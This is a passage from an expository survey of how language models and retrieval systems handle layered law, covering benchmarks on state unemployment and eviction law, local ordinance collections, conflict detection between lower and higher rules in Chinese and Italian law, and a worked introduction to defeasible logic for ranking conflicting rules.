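A model with no state-specific knowledge gives "yes" the same probability everywhere, so every pair is a tie and the score is exactly 0.5, whatever the share of yes answers. A general leaning toward yes or no doesn't change the score, because it shifts all the probabilities together. A model that ranks every pair correctly scores 1. This measure is the AUC, and Heimann and Jacob average it over all questions whose answer is yes in some jurisdictions and no in others.

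Heimann and Jacob split the jurisdictions into two sets and tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 0.56 on the first set and 0.54 on the second, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.51 and 0.56. Neither model had learned much about how the states differ. Training Qwen on 1,176 facts from the first set, using the better of their two main methods, raised its score to 0.77 on that set and 0.60 on the second.

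Real models will not score exactly 0.5, since a state's name can shift the probabilities at random. A model could also score above 0.5 by guessing that California tends to favor tenants. The measure would still suit layered law well, because a model that knew only the state's rule would score about 0.5 when asked about cities in that state, even if the rule gave the right answer for most of them.

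### Fifty-state surveys and their answer keys

Unemployment insurance is a joint program in which a federal statute sets conditions and each state writes its own law within them. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months every year writing a report of some 200 pages that compares the state laws. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into a benchmark called LaborBench. They also compiled the statutes of all 50 states and the regulations of 45 for models to search.

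They tested five models available in late 2024, most of them small or cheap, on the yes-or-no questions. The models' average F1 on the "yes" answers was 0.48 without retrieval and 0.67 with it. The published figures imply that about 42 percent of the correct answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would score about 0.59. On average, the models did worse than that program without retrieval and only a little better with it.

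Some questions are about how a state's law relates to federal law. Colorado's statute and the federal one both cover an employer who has someone at work on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one as 20 weeks, so it wrongly concluded that the two laws differ.

With retrieval, F1 varied by state from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Retrieval raised F1 by 0.30 for Idaho but only 0.05 for California, and the gain was generally smaller in more populous states (a correlation of −0.40). Models may have already learned more of those states' law. Population explains at most part of the variation between states, though, since without retrieval the best score was for Mississippi and the worst for Louisiana, and neither state is large.

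In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions to three tools for surveying the law of many states. Two are commercial products, from Westlaw and LexisNexis. The third, STARA, is a research system that some of the team had helped build. It keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, and uses a language model to judge whether the provision is relevant. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that it found.

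| Tool | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| STARA, after correction of the reference answers | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Westlaw's tool was right about 58 percent of the time, the same as if it had always answered no. Afane and colleagues report a baseline F1 of 0.67 for always answering yes, but that assumes half the answers are yes, which does not fit the rest of their table. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that came with each question. It reported that 41 states define an employer differently from federal law, when they actually repeat the federal definition. The LexisNexis tool missed most of the provisions it should have found. On a sample of 24 questions, half its answers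 changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

STARA answered yes 181 times where the Labor Department's report, which specialists update every year, had no entry. The researchers checked all of these apparent errors and found that STARA was right in 135 cases. The government's lawyers had missed, among other things, laws in five states that let people draw benefits while starting a business. The 135 omissions amount to about 8 percent of the questions.

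The corrected score of 92 percent is probably slightly too high. Afane and colleagues looked for omissions only where STARA had reported a provision, so if both STARA and the department overlooked a law, the "no" still counts as correct. They did not rescore the commercial tools. On three sample questions, 3 of LexisNexis's 8 apparent false positives and 5 of Westlaw's 47 were also correct, so rescoring would raise LexisNexis's score somewhat and Westlaw's very little.

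STARA also missed 69 provisions that the department had listed, and two questions accounted for 24 of them. The first was whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than the federal floor requires. States word such extensions in many ways, and a keyword filter that the researchers used to save computing time had discarded some of the relevant statutes. The second was whether a claimant may look only for part-time work. Utah, Oregon and Nevada settle that in regulations or policy, but STARA had searched only statutes.

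### Local ordinances

None of these tests was designed to measure knowledge of city and county law, and until recently researchers had no national collection of it to search. Private companies host most local codes on websites made for reading one page at a time, and no central index lists them. In June, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) released a national collection, described in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*. They gathered the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages, and converted the page images to text.

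The public version is smaller, with one code for each of 2,309 of the country's 3,144 counties. Where the researchers had both a county's own code and that of its largest city, they kept whichever had more pages. The counties included hold most of the population, but many of their residents live under a code that the public version leaves out. Lancaster County, Nebraska, for instance, would be represented by either Lincoln's code or the county's, and the codes of its smaller towns would not appear.

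Peskoff and colleagues state that their selection "does not determine which rule controls" for a particular person, property or business. A text's length is a poor guide to its authority. They found that county codes generally contain more zoning, while city codes contain more rules on nuisances and public order. They also found that counties have less to do with zoning in the Northeast, where towns control most land use. They advise users of the data to track whether each text comes from a city or a county.

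LOCUS contains no questions or reference answers. The researchers have held back about 7,000 other documents, to be shared only with people who sign an agreement, so that future tests can use local law that models have not seen in training. They write that such tests should require a system to identify the right layer of government, take account of state law and recognize when sources overlap. LOCUS also contains local law only as it stood when it was collected. Lincoln's council passed its wage ordinance in May 2026, so a copy of the city's code downloaded before then would not include it.

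### From a city's rule to the rule above it

Someone who has found the local rule still needs the higher rules on the same matter. *SLARD* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests this search on Chinese law, to help officials keep the local regulations they draft consistent with higher law. Its 2,627 queries are articles from 150 municipal regulations, and the candidates are 9,184 articles of provincial and national law. Annotators with legal training marked which candidates are the higher law for each municipal article. For example, Article 4 of the soil conservation rules of Jining, a city in Shandong, requires local governments to plan and fund that work. The higher rules are Article 4 of Shandong's regulations and Article 4 of the national law, both in nearly the same words.

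The best methods ranked the right article first 47 percent of the time and in the top five 82 percent of the time. BM25 came close, at 45 and 77 percent, because municipal drafters borrow much of the higher law's wording.

The figure of 47 percent probably understates how well the search worked. The test used 649 queries, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 818. Chen and colleagues seem to have counted each correct article separately, so a query with both a provincial and a national answer counted twice. If so, the highest possible score was about 79 percent, because only one article can come first, and the best methods would have put a correct article first for about 59 percent of the queries. That is still weak for a drafter who relies on the top result, but less so for one who reads the first five.

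National articles were harder to find than provincial ones for almost every method, even when Chen and colleagues searched each level separately. National law is more general and shares less of its wording with a city's rule. Language models helped little. When Qwen1.5-7B guessed the text of the higher article and the program searched for similar text, the right article came first only 18 percent of the time. The researchers tried only three models, all small and now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

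The task is also easier than preemption in one respect, because a Chinese municipal article often restates the higher-level article, while an American statute that displaces an ordinance may look nothing like it. The Alabama act that voided Birmingham's minimum wage, for example, could do so without mentioning Birmingham or $10.10.

### Why similar text may not be governing text

Most retrieval programs turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does the same with the question and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) argues that this method does not fit the structure of law. De Martim points out that similarity is the same in both directions, while a clause depends on the article that contains it and not the other way round.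 Legal rank also runs in only one direction, so the distance between the embeddings of an ordinance and a statute does not show which prevails.

Similarity also doesn't show whether a rule is in force. Brazil's constitution lists social rights in Article 6, and an amendment added housing in 2000. Someone who asks whether a right to housing existed in 1999 needs the older version, but the two versions share nearly all their words, so a search by meaning provides no good basis for choosing between them. Expired rules can mislead more careful systems too. STARA cited a Michigan method for calculating benefits that the state still prints in its code but that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

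A court can change the law without changing its written text. Brazilian courts reversed themselves in 2009, 2016 and 2019 on whether a convicted person may be jailed before the last appeal, although the constitutional clause they were interpreting stayed the same. In Lincoln, the July 2026 injunction blocked the wage ordinance but did not alter its wording.

de Martim proposes that a legal database record the rank of each provision, the dates on which it was in force and the official acts that changed its status. The program would consult these records first and leave the language model to interpret the question and write the answer. De Martim reports no experiment, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Part of the remedy is already routine, since Zheng and colleagues filtered their search by state. A capable model can also notice some expired rules unaided, because the Michigan provision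 gives its own cutoff date.

Displacement is harder to handle in this way because the displaced text usually contains no sign of it and often no official has recorded it. De Martim accepts that a search program should report what an authority has decided about such conflicts and flag what remains open, rather than settle them itself. In September 2026, a complete record for Lincoln's ordinance would have shown an injunction and an unfinished lawsuit. The reader or the model would still have had to work out from the two texts whether the ordinance conflicts with the state's wage act.

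## Detecting a conflict between a lower rule and a higher one

Once a search has found both Lincoln's wage ordinance and Nebraska's wage act, someone has to decide whether they conflict. Researchers have tested this step separately by giving a model the text of both provisions. The most direct evidence on rules of different rank comes from China and Italy.

### Chinese provisions and the law above them

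Chinese officials review thousands of lower-level provisions every year, as Liu and Tan explain in *TypedCSIP* (2026). They compare each one with the higher law on the same matter and draft a correction where they find a conflict. Zhao, Xu and colleagues turned this kind of review into a benchmark called LCR-CN (*Scientific Data*, 2026). It pairs 6,995 lower-level provisions with the higher law that each must follow. A model must label each pair as a conflict over responsibility, condition, sanction or definition, or as no conflict. Legal experts also revised the conflicting provisions to remove the conflict while changing as little else as possible.

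In an invented example, a national law lets county regulators fine an unlicensed food stall between 500 and 5,000 yuan, and a city's regulation sets the fine at 2,000 to 20,000 yuan for the same offense. China's Administrative Penalty Law requires local regulations to stay within the range of penalties that national law sets, so this is a sanction conflict. The expert's revision would replace the city's figures with the national ones and leave the rest of the article alone. If the city's article instead gave a different agency the power to fine, that would presumably be a responsibility conflict. Requiring a license only of stalls open more than 30 days a year would be a condition conflict, and defining "food stall" more narrowly than the national law would be a definition conflict. Any of these conflicts may involve only a few words in a long article.

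The LCR-CN test set has 696 records, of which 574 are conflicts and 122 are not. A program that always reported a conflict would be right about whether one exists 82 percent of the time. To keep common labels from dominating the score, researchers use macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so the 48 definition conflicts count as much as the 229 responsibility conflicts.

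Liu and Tan rebuilt the kind of standard classifier that Zhao and colleagues had used as a baseline. They trained it on 4,828 records, starting from either Chinese RoBERTa, a small language model trained on general text, or SAILER, another small model trained on Chinese legal text. Over 18 training runs, the classifiers averaged a macro-F1 of 83.5 with RoBERTa and 83.3 with SAILER. These classifiers output a label instead of writing an answer, and they read at most 512 tokens (characters or pieces of words), so the program truncates longer pairs. The scores measure how well a specially trained classifier can assign these labels, and a general chatbot could do better or worse.

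### Learning from the experts' revisions

The standard classifier learns only from the final label, and that label doesn't show which words in a long provision caused the conflict. The expert's revision does show this, and Liu and Tan designed TypedCSIP to use it.

The method first trains the model to produce four scores for each pair of provisions, one for each type of conflict. Call the higher provision A, the conflicting lower provision B and the expert's revision R. If the conflict is of type t, training reduces this sum:

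loss = L(s_t(A,B), 1) + Σ_k L(s_k(A,R), 0) + Σ_(k≠t) (s_k(A,B) − s_k(A,R))²

Here s_k is the score for conflict type k, and L is a penalty that grows as a score moves away from its target, which is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The first term pushes up the score for the correct type on the original provision. The second pushes down all four scores on the revised version. The third penalizes any change in the other three scores between the two versions, so that the model links the expert's edit to one type of conflict. In the food stall example, replacing the fines should lower the sanction score and leave the others unchanged.

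In a second stage, the model learns to choose one of the five labels using only A and B. The test input never includes a revision.

TypedCSIP raised macro-F1 by 0.92 points with RoBERTa and 1.29 points with SAILER. Both results met the criteria Liu and Tan had publicly registered before running the experiments, which required an average gain of at least 0.8 points and a 95 percent confidence interval above zero. Those intervals account for random differences between training runs, but not for the choice of test records. When Liu and Tan resampled the records instead, the interval for RoBERTa ran from −0.4 to +2.3 points, so a different sample of provisions might have shown no gain.

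The improvement seems to come from the revisions. Extra training on the same provisions without them produced a gain of only 0.15 points, compared with 1.14 for a simpler version of TypedCSIP. Liu and Tan did not try the obvious simpler alternative of adding each revised provision to the ordinary training data as an example of "no conflict", so the elaborate loss may be unnecessary.

### Test records that resemble the training data

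For 452 of the 696 test records, the training data contain a record with the same higher law and the same revision. Only five exact pairs of higher and lower provisions appear in both sets. The larger overlap arises because several lower provisions can violate the same higher rule, and experts then correct them all to the same text.

Using the same national article in the training and test data can inflate scores. Suppose the training data include one city's excessive fine for food stalls, labeled as a sanction conflict, and the test includes another city's excessive fine under the same article. A model could learn to associate that article with the label "sanction" and repeat the label without comparing the figures. It would get the test record right but fail on a national article it had never seen, such as one in a newly passed law.

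According to the published counts, all 452 overlapping records are conflicts. They make up 79 percent of the conflicts in the test, leaving only 122 without this kind of overlap. By a looser measure, 548 test records overlap, because they share at least their higher law with a training record.

Liu and Tan found that the overlap does not explain the advantage of their method, TypedCSIP. On the 244 records without a matching higher law and revision, TypedCSIP gained 3.1 points with RoBERTa and 2.4 with SAILER. On the overlapping records, it lost 0.3 points with RoBERTa and gained 0.8 with SAILER.

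This result doesn't rule out that the overlap inflated the baseline score of about 83, because the overlap could have helped both the standard classifier and TypedCSIP. Liu and Tan report a lower macro-F1 on the overlapping records, but this doesn't show that those records were no easier. They include no pairs labeled "no conflict", and the scoring program gives an absent label an F1 of zero, so even a perfect model would score only 80 on them. A fairer comparison would be the share of conflicts that the classifier labeled correctly with and without overlap, which Liu and Tan do not report.

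Recognizing a conflict may be the easy part of LCR-CN. Among the records without overlap, TypedCSIP raised the average F1 for each conflict type by between 0.8 and 8.7 points, but the F1 for "no conflict" changed by only −0.02 points with RoBERTa and 0.00 with SAILER. Because that score barely moved over 18 runs, it may already be close to its maximum. If so, the classifiers nearly always identified provisions that were free of conflict, and most of their errors came from naming the wrong type. They might be relying on a difference in style between provisions with and without conflicts. Showing a classifier only the lower provision would test this, because a conflict can't be properly detected without the higher provision.

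Skill at labeling conflicts did not help Liu and Tan's trained model find the higher law. On the corresponding search task in LCR-CN, the model ranked the right law first 21 percentage points less often than the original RoBERTa did. Chen and colleagues had already found this search difficult with Chinese municipal regulations.

### Conflicts decided by Italy's Constitutional Court

For LCR-CN, experts decided for themselves whether two provisions conflicted. *Clash-of-Leges* (Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, 2026) instead takes its answers from Italy's Constitutional Court. A judge who doubts that a law is constitutional can refer the question to the Court, and the national government can challenge a regional law there directly. The Court may find a challenge founded and strike down all or part of the law, or find it unfounded. It may also declare the challenge inadmissible, which means that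 it does not decide the merits (*Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, 2024).

Clash-of-Leges contains 632 pairs of provisions that the Court found to be in conflict. The second provision in each pair comes from either the constitution or another law. The pairs without a conflict come from challenges that the Court rejected as unfounded, so their provisions are at least close enough for someone to have argued that they conflicted. Random pairs would have been too easy, since a model could tell from the topics alone that a fishing rule and a tax rule don't conflict.

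These labels can be misleading, though, because the Court sometimes rejects a challenge by interpreting the law in a way that avoids the conflict. Two texts that conflict on a plain reading may then be labeled "no conflict". A model given only the texts lacks the interpretation that the label depends on.

A single legal expert reviewed all the rulings. Italiani and colleagues justify this by arguing that the Court's standard wording makes the conflicting provisions easy to recognize. That argument is reasonable for the yes-or-no question of whether there is a conflict, which the judges had already answered. It is weaker for rulings that cite several provisions, where a second expert might have paired different ones.

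In one conflict between national and regional law, a region had set the fee that hydroelectric plants with a nominal power above 220 kilowatts pay for using water. The national parliament and the regions share authority over energy. The Court objected that the region had not based the fee on "average nominal power". Asked to explain the conflict, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, wrote that the region used "efficient power" instead of nominal power, and that this made the charge more accurate and fair. The model identified roughly where the texts differed, but it gave a policy argument for the region's rule and left out the legal problem, which was that the region had departed from a national principle.

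### Few false alarms and many misses

Italiani and colleagues trained only models that fit on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They trained four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on 1,010 pairs and tested them on 127 others. They also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two much larger models from late 2024 and early 2025, with no training on the task and no examples in the prompt. They gave the models the provisions in Italian and in a Google translation into English. The table leaves out SaulLM-7B, a legal model they tested only in English, with an F1 of 54.2. Precision, recall and F1 are out of 100.

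| Model | Italian precision | Italian recall | Italian F1 | English precision | English recall | English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained | 83.9 | 65.0 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 85.7 | 52.5 | 65.1 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 76.5 | 32.5 | 45.6 | 90.2 | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 89.2 | 41.2 | 56.4 | 86.7 | 32.5 | 47.3 |
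| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 93.8 | 37.5 | 53.6 | 87.0 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| Always answering "conflict" | 63.0 | 100.0 | 77.3 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 77.3 |

The last row is calculated from the published scores, which imply that 80 of the 127 test pairs were conflicts. A program that always answered "conflict" would have a higher F1 than every model in Italian and all but two in English. F1 favors such a program because it does not count pairs correctly identified as not conflicting. The program's accuracy would be 63 percent, only modestly below that of the best models, LLaMA in Italian (70 percent) and Gemma in English (76 percent). GPT-4o was less accurate than the program, at 60 percent in Italian and 54 percent in English.

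Italiani and colleagues conclude that a model's size cannot make up for training on the task. But the scores could also reflect how readily each model answered yes. In Italian, GPT-4o wrongly reported a conflict in only 4 of the 47 pairs without one, but it missed 47 of the 80 real conflicts. LLaMA, which was trained on the task, wrongly reported 10 conflicts and missed 28. GPT-4o may have required stronger evidence before answering yes, while LLaMA may have learned from training how often yes was correct. The models' written explanations give this reading some support. Italiani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade them for factual accuracy, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did markedly better than the small trained models. The AUC, which Heimann and Jacob used for eviction law, would help to separate the two possibilities because a general leaning toward yes or no does not affect it.

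The models detected conflicts with state laws better than conflicts with the constitution. Italiani and colleagues suggest this is because a constitutional article often doesn't mention what causes the conflict. An article guaranteeing equality, for instance, doesn't mention fees for beach concessions. The models also did better on regional laws, probably because more than half of those pairs set a regional law against a state law. By this reasoning, American conflicts between two specific numbers should be easier to detect than obstruction of a federal purpose. In *Geier*, the car buyer's claim conflicted with the regulators' plan to introduce airbags gradually, and a model would need more than the text of the safety standard to infer that plan.

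These scores no longer measure what the best models can do, but they still show why a test of conflict detection should report misses and false alarms separately. A city attorney who relied on GPT-4o's answer of "no conflict" would have been trusting a model that missed most of the conflicts in the test.

### Conflicts that a search never brings together

Someone reviewing a whole body of rules has to find the pairs that might conflict. Two recent studies of organizations' internal policies measured how much harder it is for a program to detect conflicts when it has to find those pairs itself. Neither study involves rules of different legal rank, but a city checking its code against state law would have the same difficulty.

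Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, describe a system that one American police department is trying out on its roughly 84 policy documents. They tested it on 302 pairs of passages, 26 of which conflicted. The system recognized 23 of the 26 conflicts when it was given both passages, and 16 when it had to search for the matching passage. A second design retrieved the passages with the most similar meaning and then judged them. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would catch only about 42 percent of conflicts, because the search would find 57 percent of the matching passages and the judging model would recognize 73 percent of those.

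In one conflict, a rule forbids narcotics officers from ever wearing a uniform off duty, and another requires officers to wear one on extra-duty jobs. The rules share so little wording that a similarity search for either one did not return the other among its top 20 passages. Other search methods did not help. The better design avoids this problem by checking every section of one document against every requirement in another, first with a cheap model and then with a stronger one.

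With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the stronger model and both passages supplied, the system recognized 88 percent of the conflicts. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 in that role, it recognized only 42 percent. Baker and colleagues had written their instructions with Sonnet in mind, so the drop may reflect how Opus interpreted them. This result, like GPT-4o's on Italian law, shows that a capable model can miss many conflicts if it defines conflict strictly. However, the sample is small, and other models wrote and reviewed the labels, with people checking only the disputed ones.

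Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, found that surrounding text helps with both finding possible contradictions and judging whether they are real. They wrote contradictions into 100 personnel policies from a local government and 43 from the University of South Florida. A sentence such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" means little outside its document, so they had a model add a short description of its purpose before the search. On the university's policies, this raised the share of contradictions with a correct match among the first 20 results from 74 to 98 percent. When they also showed GPT-5.1 the neighboring clauses, its false alarms on the local government's policies fell from 29 to 5, often because an exception in the next clause resolved the apparent conflict, but it found slightly fewer of the real contradictions, 76 out of 100 instead of 81.

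Contradictions between two documents were much harder to find than those within one. On the local government's policies, the models found 82 to 94 percent of the contradictions within a document but only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. Conflicts between layers of law are always between documents. Since Sami and colleagues wrote these contradictions themselves, real ones may be easier or harder to find. Their system also found five contradictions that already existed in published policies. In one, two university policies required different forms for the same discrimination report.

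### Detecting a conflict without deciding which rule prevails

In both of these policy studies, two rules conflict only if nobody can follow both. American preemption is broader, since federal law displaced Arizona's registration rule and California's slaughterhouse ban even though people could have obeyed the federal and state rules together. A model that looked only for incompatible instructions would miss those cases. LCR-CN's labels could instead lead to false positives. A classifier that has learned to treat a city's departure from the national figure as a conflict might also flag a city minimum wage above the federal floor.

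A correct label also leaves open which rule prevails. In LCR-CN the higher law always does, and the experts revise only the lower provision. A model that wrongly assumed that the later or the more specific rule prevails could still label every pair correctly, because it never has to name the winner. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model detects a conflict and recognizes its type, but not whether it can choose the right order of precedence. (The revisions could be useful for that purpose too, as material for paired test questions.)

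The Italian answers are harder to interpret, because whether a regional law conflicts with a national one can depend on which legislature has power over the subject. If the regions had sole power over energy, the hydroelectric fee could differ from the national formula without any conflict. A model that answered "no" might have missed the difference between the two formulas, or it might have noticed the difference and wrongly concluded that the region was free to choose its own. The yes-or-no score does not distinguish a failure to compare the texts from a failure to understand the hierarchy.

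The dispute over Vista's fire stations shows why detecting a conflict and deciding which rule governs need separate questions. A model given California's prevailing wage law and the city's decision not to follow it would be right to report a conflict. If it then assumed that the higher government's rule prevails, which is a safe assumption throughout LCR-CN, it would tell the city to pay the prevailing wage. The California Supreme Court held that the city did not have to.

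## Encoding precedence in defeasible logic

Since the 1990s, researchers in legal informatics have had formal methods for deciding which of two conflicting rules prevails. They write each provision as an if-then rule, record which rules outrank which, and have a program derive the answer. Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute introduced, is one of the simpler and faster ways to do this.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a program used conflicting rules to derive both that a shop may hand out plastic bags and that it may not, it could also derive any unrelated claim, such as that the shop owes the city a million dollars. In defeasible logic, a rule establishes its conclusion only if no competing rule defeats it, so a set of rules can include a general rule, its exceptions and a contrary rule from another government.

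### The five parts of a defeasible theory

A defeasible theory is a collection of facts and rules. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* (Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, 2005) divides it into five parts, which the table illustrates with a city's ban on plastic bags. Here "may" stands for "the shop may hand out the bag", and ¬ means "not".

| Part | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
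| Fact | plastic | This bag is plastic. |
| Strict rule | polyethylene → plastic | Anything made of polyethylene is plastic, without exception. |
| Defeasible rule | plastic, city ⇒ ¬may | In the city, a shop normally may not hand out a plastic bag. |
| Defeater | medicine ⤳ may | If the bag holds medicine, the ban might not apply. |
| Superiority relation | state > ban | If the rules named "state" and "ban" both apply, "state" wins. |

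A defeater can only block a conclusion. The defeater in the table would stop a program from concluding that the shop may not hand out a bag of medicine, but it would not establish that the shop may do so.

The superiority relation must not contain cycles, such as two rules that each outrank the other. It matters only between rules with opposite conclusions, so ranking a state wage rule above a city parking rule changes nothing.

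### The proof condition

A program builds a proof line by line and tags each line. For any statement q, with opposite ~q, there are four possible tags:

- +Δq: facts and strict rules alone prove q.
- −Δq: the program has shown that facts and strict rules cannot prove q.
- +∂q: the program has proved q defeasibly.
- −∂q: the program has shown that it cannot prove q even defeasibly.

If the program already has +Δq, it may add +∂q at once. Otherwise it must meet three requirements:

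1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies, because earlier lines establish all its conditions.
2. An earlier line shows −Δ~q, so the opposite has no strict proof.
3. Every rule for ~q, including defeaters, either fails to apply or loses to an applicable strict or defeasible rule for q that outranks it.

Here A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, R[q] is the set of rules that conclude q, and Rsd[q] is the same set without the defeaters. The sign ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

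```
+∂q  if   +Δq,
     or   ∃r ∈ Rsd[q]  ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a
          and  −Δ~q
          and  ∀s ∈ R[~q]:  either  ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a
                            or      ∃t ∈ Rsd[q]: t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a
```

To prove −∂q, the program must show that q has no strict proof and that at least one of the three requirements fails.

The rule t that beats an opposing rule need not be the rule that supported q. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2000), in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe the two sides as teams and give the platypus as an example. Being a monotreme and having fur suggest that it is a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill suggest that it is not. Suppose the monotreme rule outranks only the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks only the bill rule. The program still concludes that a platypus is a mammal, because each opposing rule loses to a rule on the other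 team. Similarly, a shop's permission could survive a city ban and a county ban if one state statute overrode the city ban and another overrode the county ban.

### The bag ban, line by line

Suppose a city forbids shops to hand out plastic bags, state law permits it, and the state rule outranks the city's. The theory has two facts, two defeasible rules and one ranking:

- Facts: plastic, city
- state: plastic ⇒ may
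- ban: plastic, city ⇒ ¬may
- state > ban

The proof that the shop may hand out the bag takes four lines:

1. +Δ plastic. This is a fact.
2. +∂ plastic. This follows from line 1, since a strict proof is enough.
3. −Δ ¬may. The statement "¬may" is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it.
4. +∂ may. The rule "state" applies by line 2, and line 3 excludes a strict proof of the opposite. The only rule for the opposite is "ban", and "state" outranks it.

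The program can add a fifth line, −∂ ¬may, because the ban has no strict proof and no rule for the ban outranks the applicable rule "state", which opposes it. The proof never uses the fact that the shop is in the city, because the state rule would prevail wherever the shop was.

### Adding a savings clause

Now suppose the state act preserves local bag bans adopted before 2020, and the city adopted its ban in 2018. The encoder adds a fact, "old", and a rule with its own ranking:

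- saved: plastic, city, old ⇒ ¬may
- saved > state

The new proof reaches the opposite answer:

1. +Δ plastic, +Δ city and +Δ old. These are facts.
2. +∂ plastic, +∂ city and +∂ old. These follow from line 1.
3. −Δ may. The statement "may" is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it.
4. +∂ ¬may. The rule "saved" applies by line 2, and line 3 excludes a strict proof of the opposite. The only rule for the opposite is "state", and "saved" outranks it.

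The shop may not hand out the bag, even though "state > ban" is still in the theory. The savings clause is also state law and outranks the general permission because it is more specific, so no city rule has to override a state rule.

An encoder could easily make the mistake of writing this clause as a defeater, because it seems merely to switch off the state's permission. A defeater cannot help to prove anything, so the original ban would still have to beat "state" by itself, and the ban doesn't outrank "state". The program would prove neither that the shop may hand out the bag nor that it may not.

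The date is another weak point. If nobody enters "old" as a fact, the program finds no support for it and derives −∂ old. It then does not apply the savings clause, and the answer goes back to "may". The program therefore treats an ordinance whose date nobody looked up the same as one from 2021.

### Conflicts without a ranking

Without the savings clause and the ranking, only the state's permission and the city's ban remain. Both rules apply and neither outranks the other, so the program derives both −∂ may and −∂ ¬may. This means it can prove that no conclusion is available about whether the shop may hand out the bag.

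Antoniou and colleagues (2005) prove that every statement ends up either defeasibly proved or shown to be unprovable, as long as the rules do not depend on one another in a circle. They also cite an earlier proof that the program never reaches contradictory conclusions unless the facts and strict rules already contradict each other. With consistent facts and strict rules, a question about the bag therefore has three possible results: permitted, forbidden or unresolved. An evaluator should be careful with "unresolved", because it can mean either that the law is open or that the encoder forgot a ranking.

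Versions of the logic also differ in how they treat the consequences of an unresolved conflict. Suppose one rule imposes a fine if the bag is forbidden, and another provides that shops normally owe no fine. Under the proof condition above, the program cannot prove that the bag is forbidden, so the fine rule does not apply and the program concludes that the shop owes no fine. In other versions, the doubt about the bag carries over to the fine, and the program draws no conclusion about whether the shop owes it. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, note that lawyers may want the doubt to carry over in some settings. Flora-2's *Defeasible Reasoning*, part of the documentation for a rule-programming system, warns that the many versions proposed since 1994 differ in subtle ways. Anyone who uses defeasible logic to produce reference answers therefore has to name the version.

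### Deriving the ranking from the sources

Someone encoding the law can rank two rules by hand, but not a state code against the ordinances of all its cities. Encoders usually derive the ranking from legal principles such as the three maxims, as *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes.

To turn *lex superior* into a recipe, the encoder labels each rule with its source and puts the sources in order, say federal, state, city. The program then fills in the superiority relation:

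r > s if r and s have opposite conclusions and the source of r outranks the source of s.

For the bags, this gives "state > ban" without anyone writing it down. It doesn't rank "saved" against "state" in the savings clause, because both rules come from the state. The program needs *lex specialis* there, which makes the more specific rule prevail. That rule is "saved", because it has every condition of "state" and two more.

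The label for the rule "saved" needs some thought because the rule combines a ban from the ordinance with a clause in the state act that preserves it. If the encoder labeled the rule "city", the recipe would rank "state" above it and the savings clause would have no effect.

A program also cannot simply pool the rankings from all three maxims. If the ordinance is newer than the state act, *lex posterior* gives "ban > state" while *lex superior* gives "state > ban", so the combined ranking is circular. *Logic Programs with Compiled Preferences* describes the same clash between municipal and state laws and calls for "higher-order preferences" to settle it. The simplest such preference is the usual one, which puts *lex superior* first.

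### Rankings that are themselves in dispute

All of this assumes that someone has fixed the order of sources and maxims beforehand, but lawyers often argue about that order. Brewka (1996), in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, therefore wrote the maxims as defeasible rules, so that a program could derive a ranking the same way as any other conclusion.

His example concerns a creditor with a claim on a ship as security for a debt. The creditor has possession of the ship but has not filed a financing statement, and wants to know whether the claim is perfected, which roughly means protected against other creditors. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, but the federal Ship Mortgage Act requires filing. *Lex posterior* favors the Code because it is newer, while *lex superior* favors the Act because it ranks higher.

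Brewka's method derived nothing from these rules beyond the facts, because the two statutes blocked each other and so did the two maxims. He then added a line ranking *lex superior* above *lex posterior* for this pair of laws. In the next round of reasoning, the method derived that the Act outranks the Code, and in the round after that, that the claim is not perfected. Brewka's logic differs technically from the one set out above, but an unranked conflict has the same effect in both.

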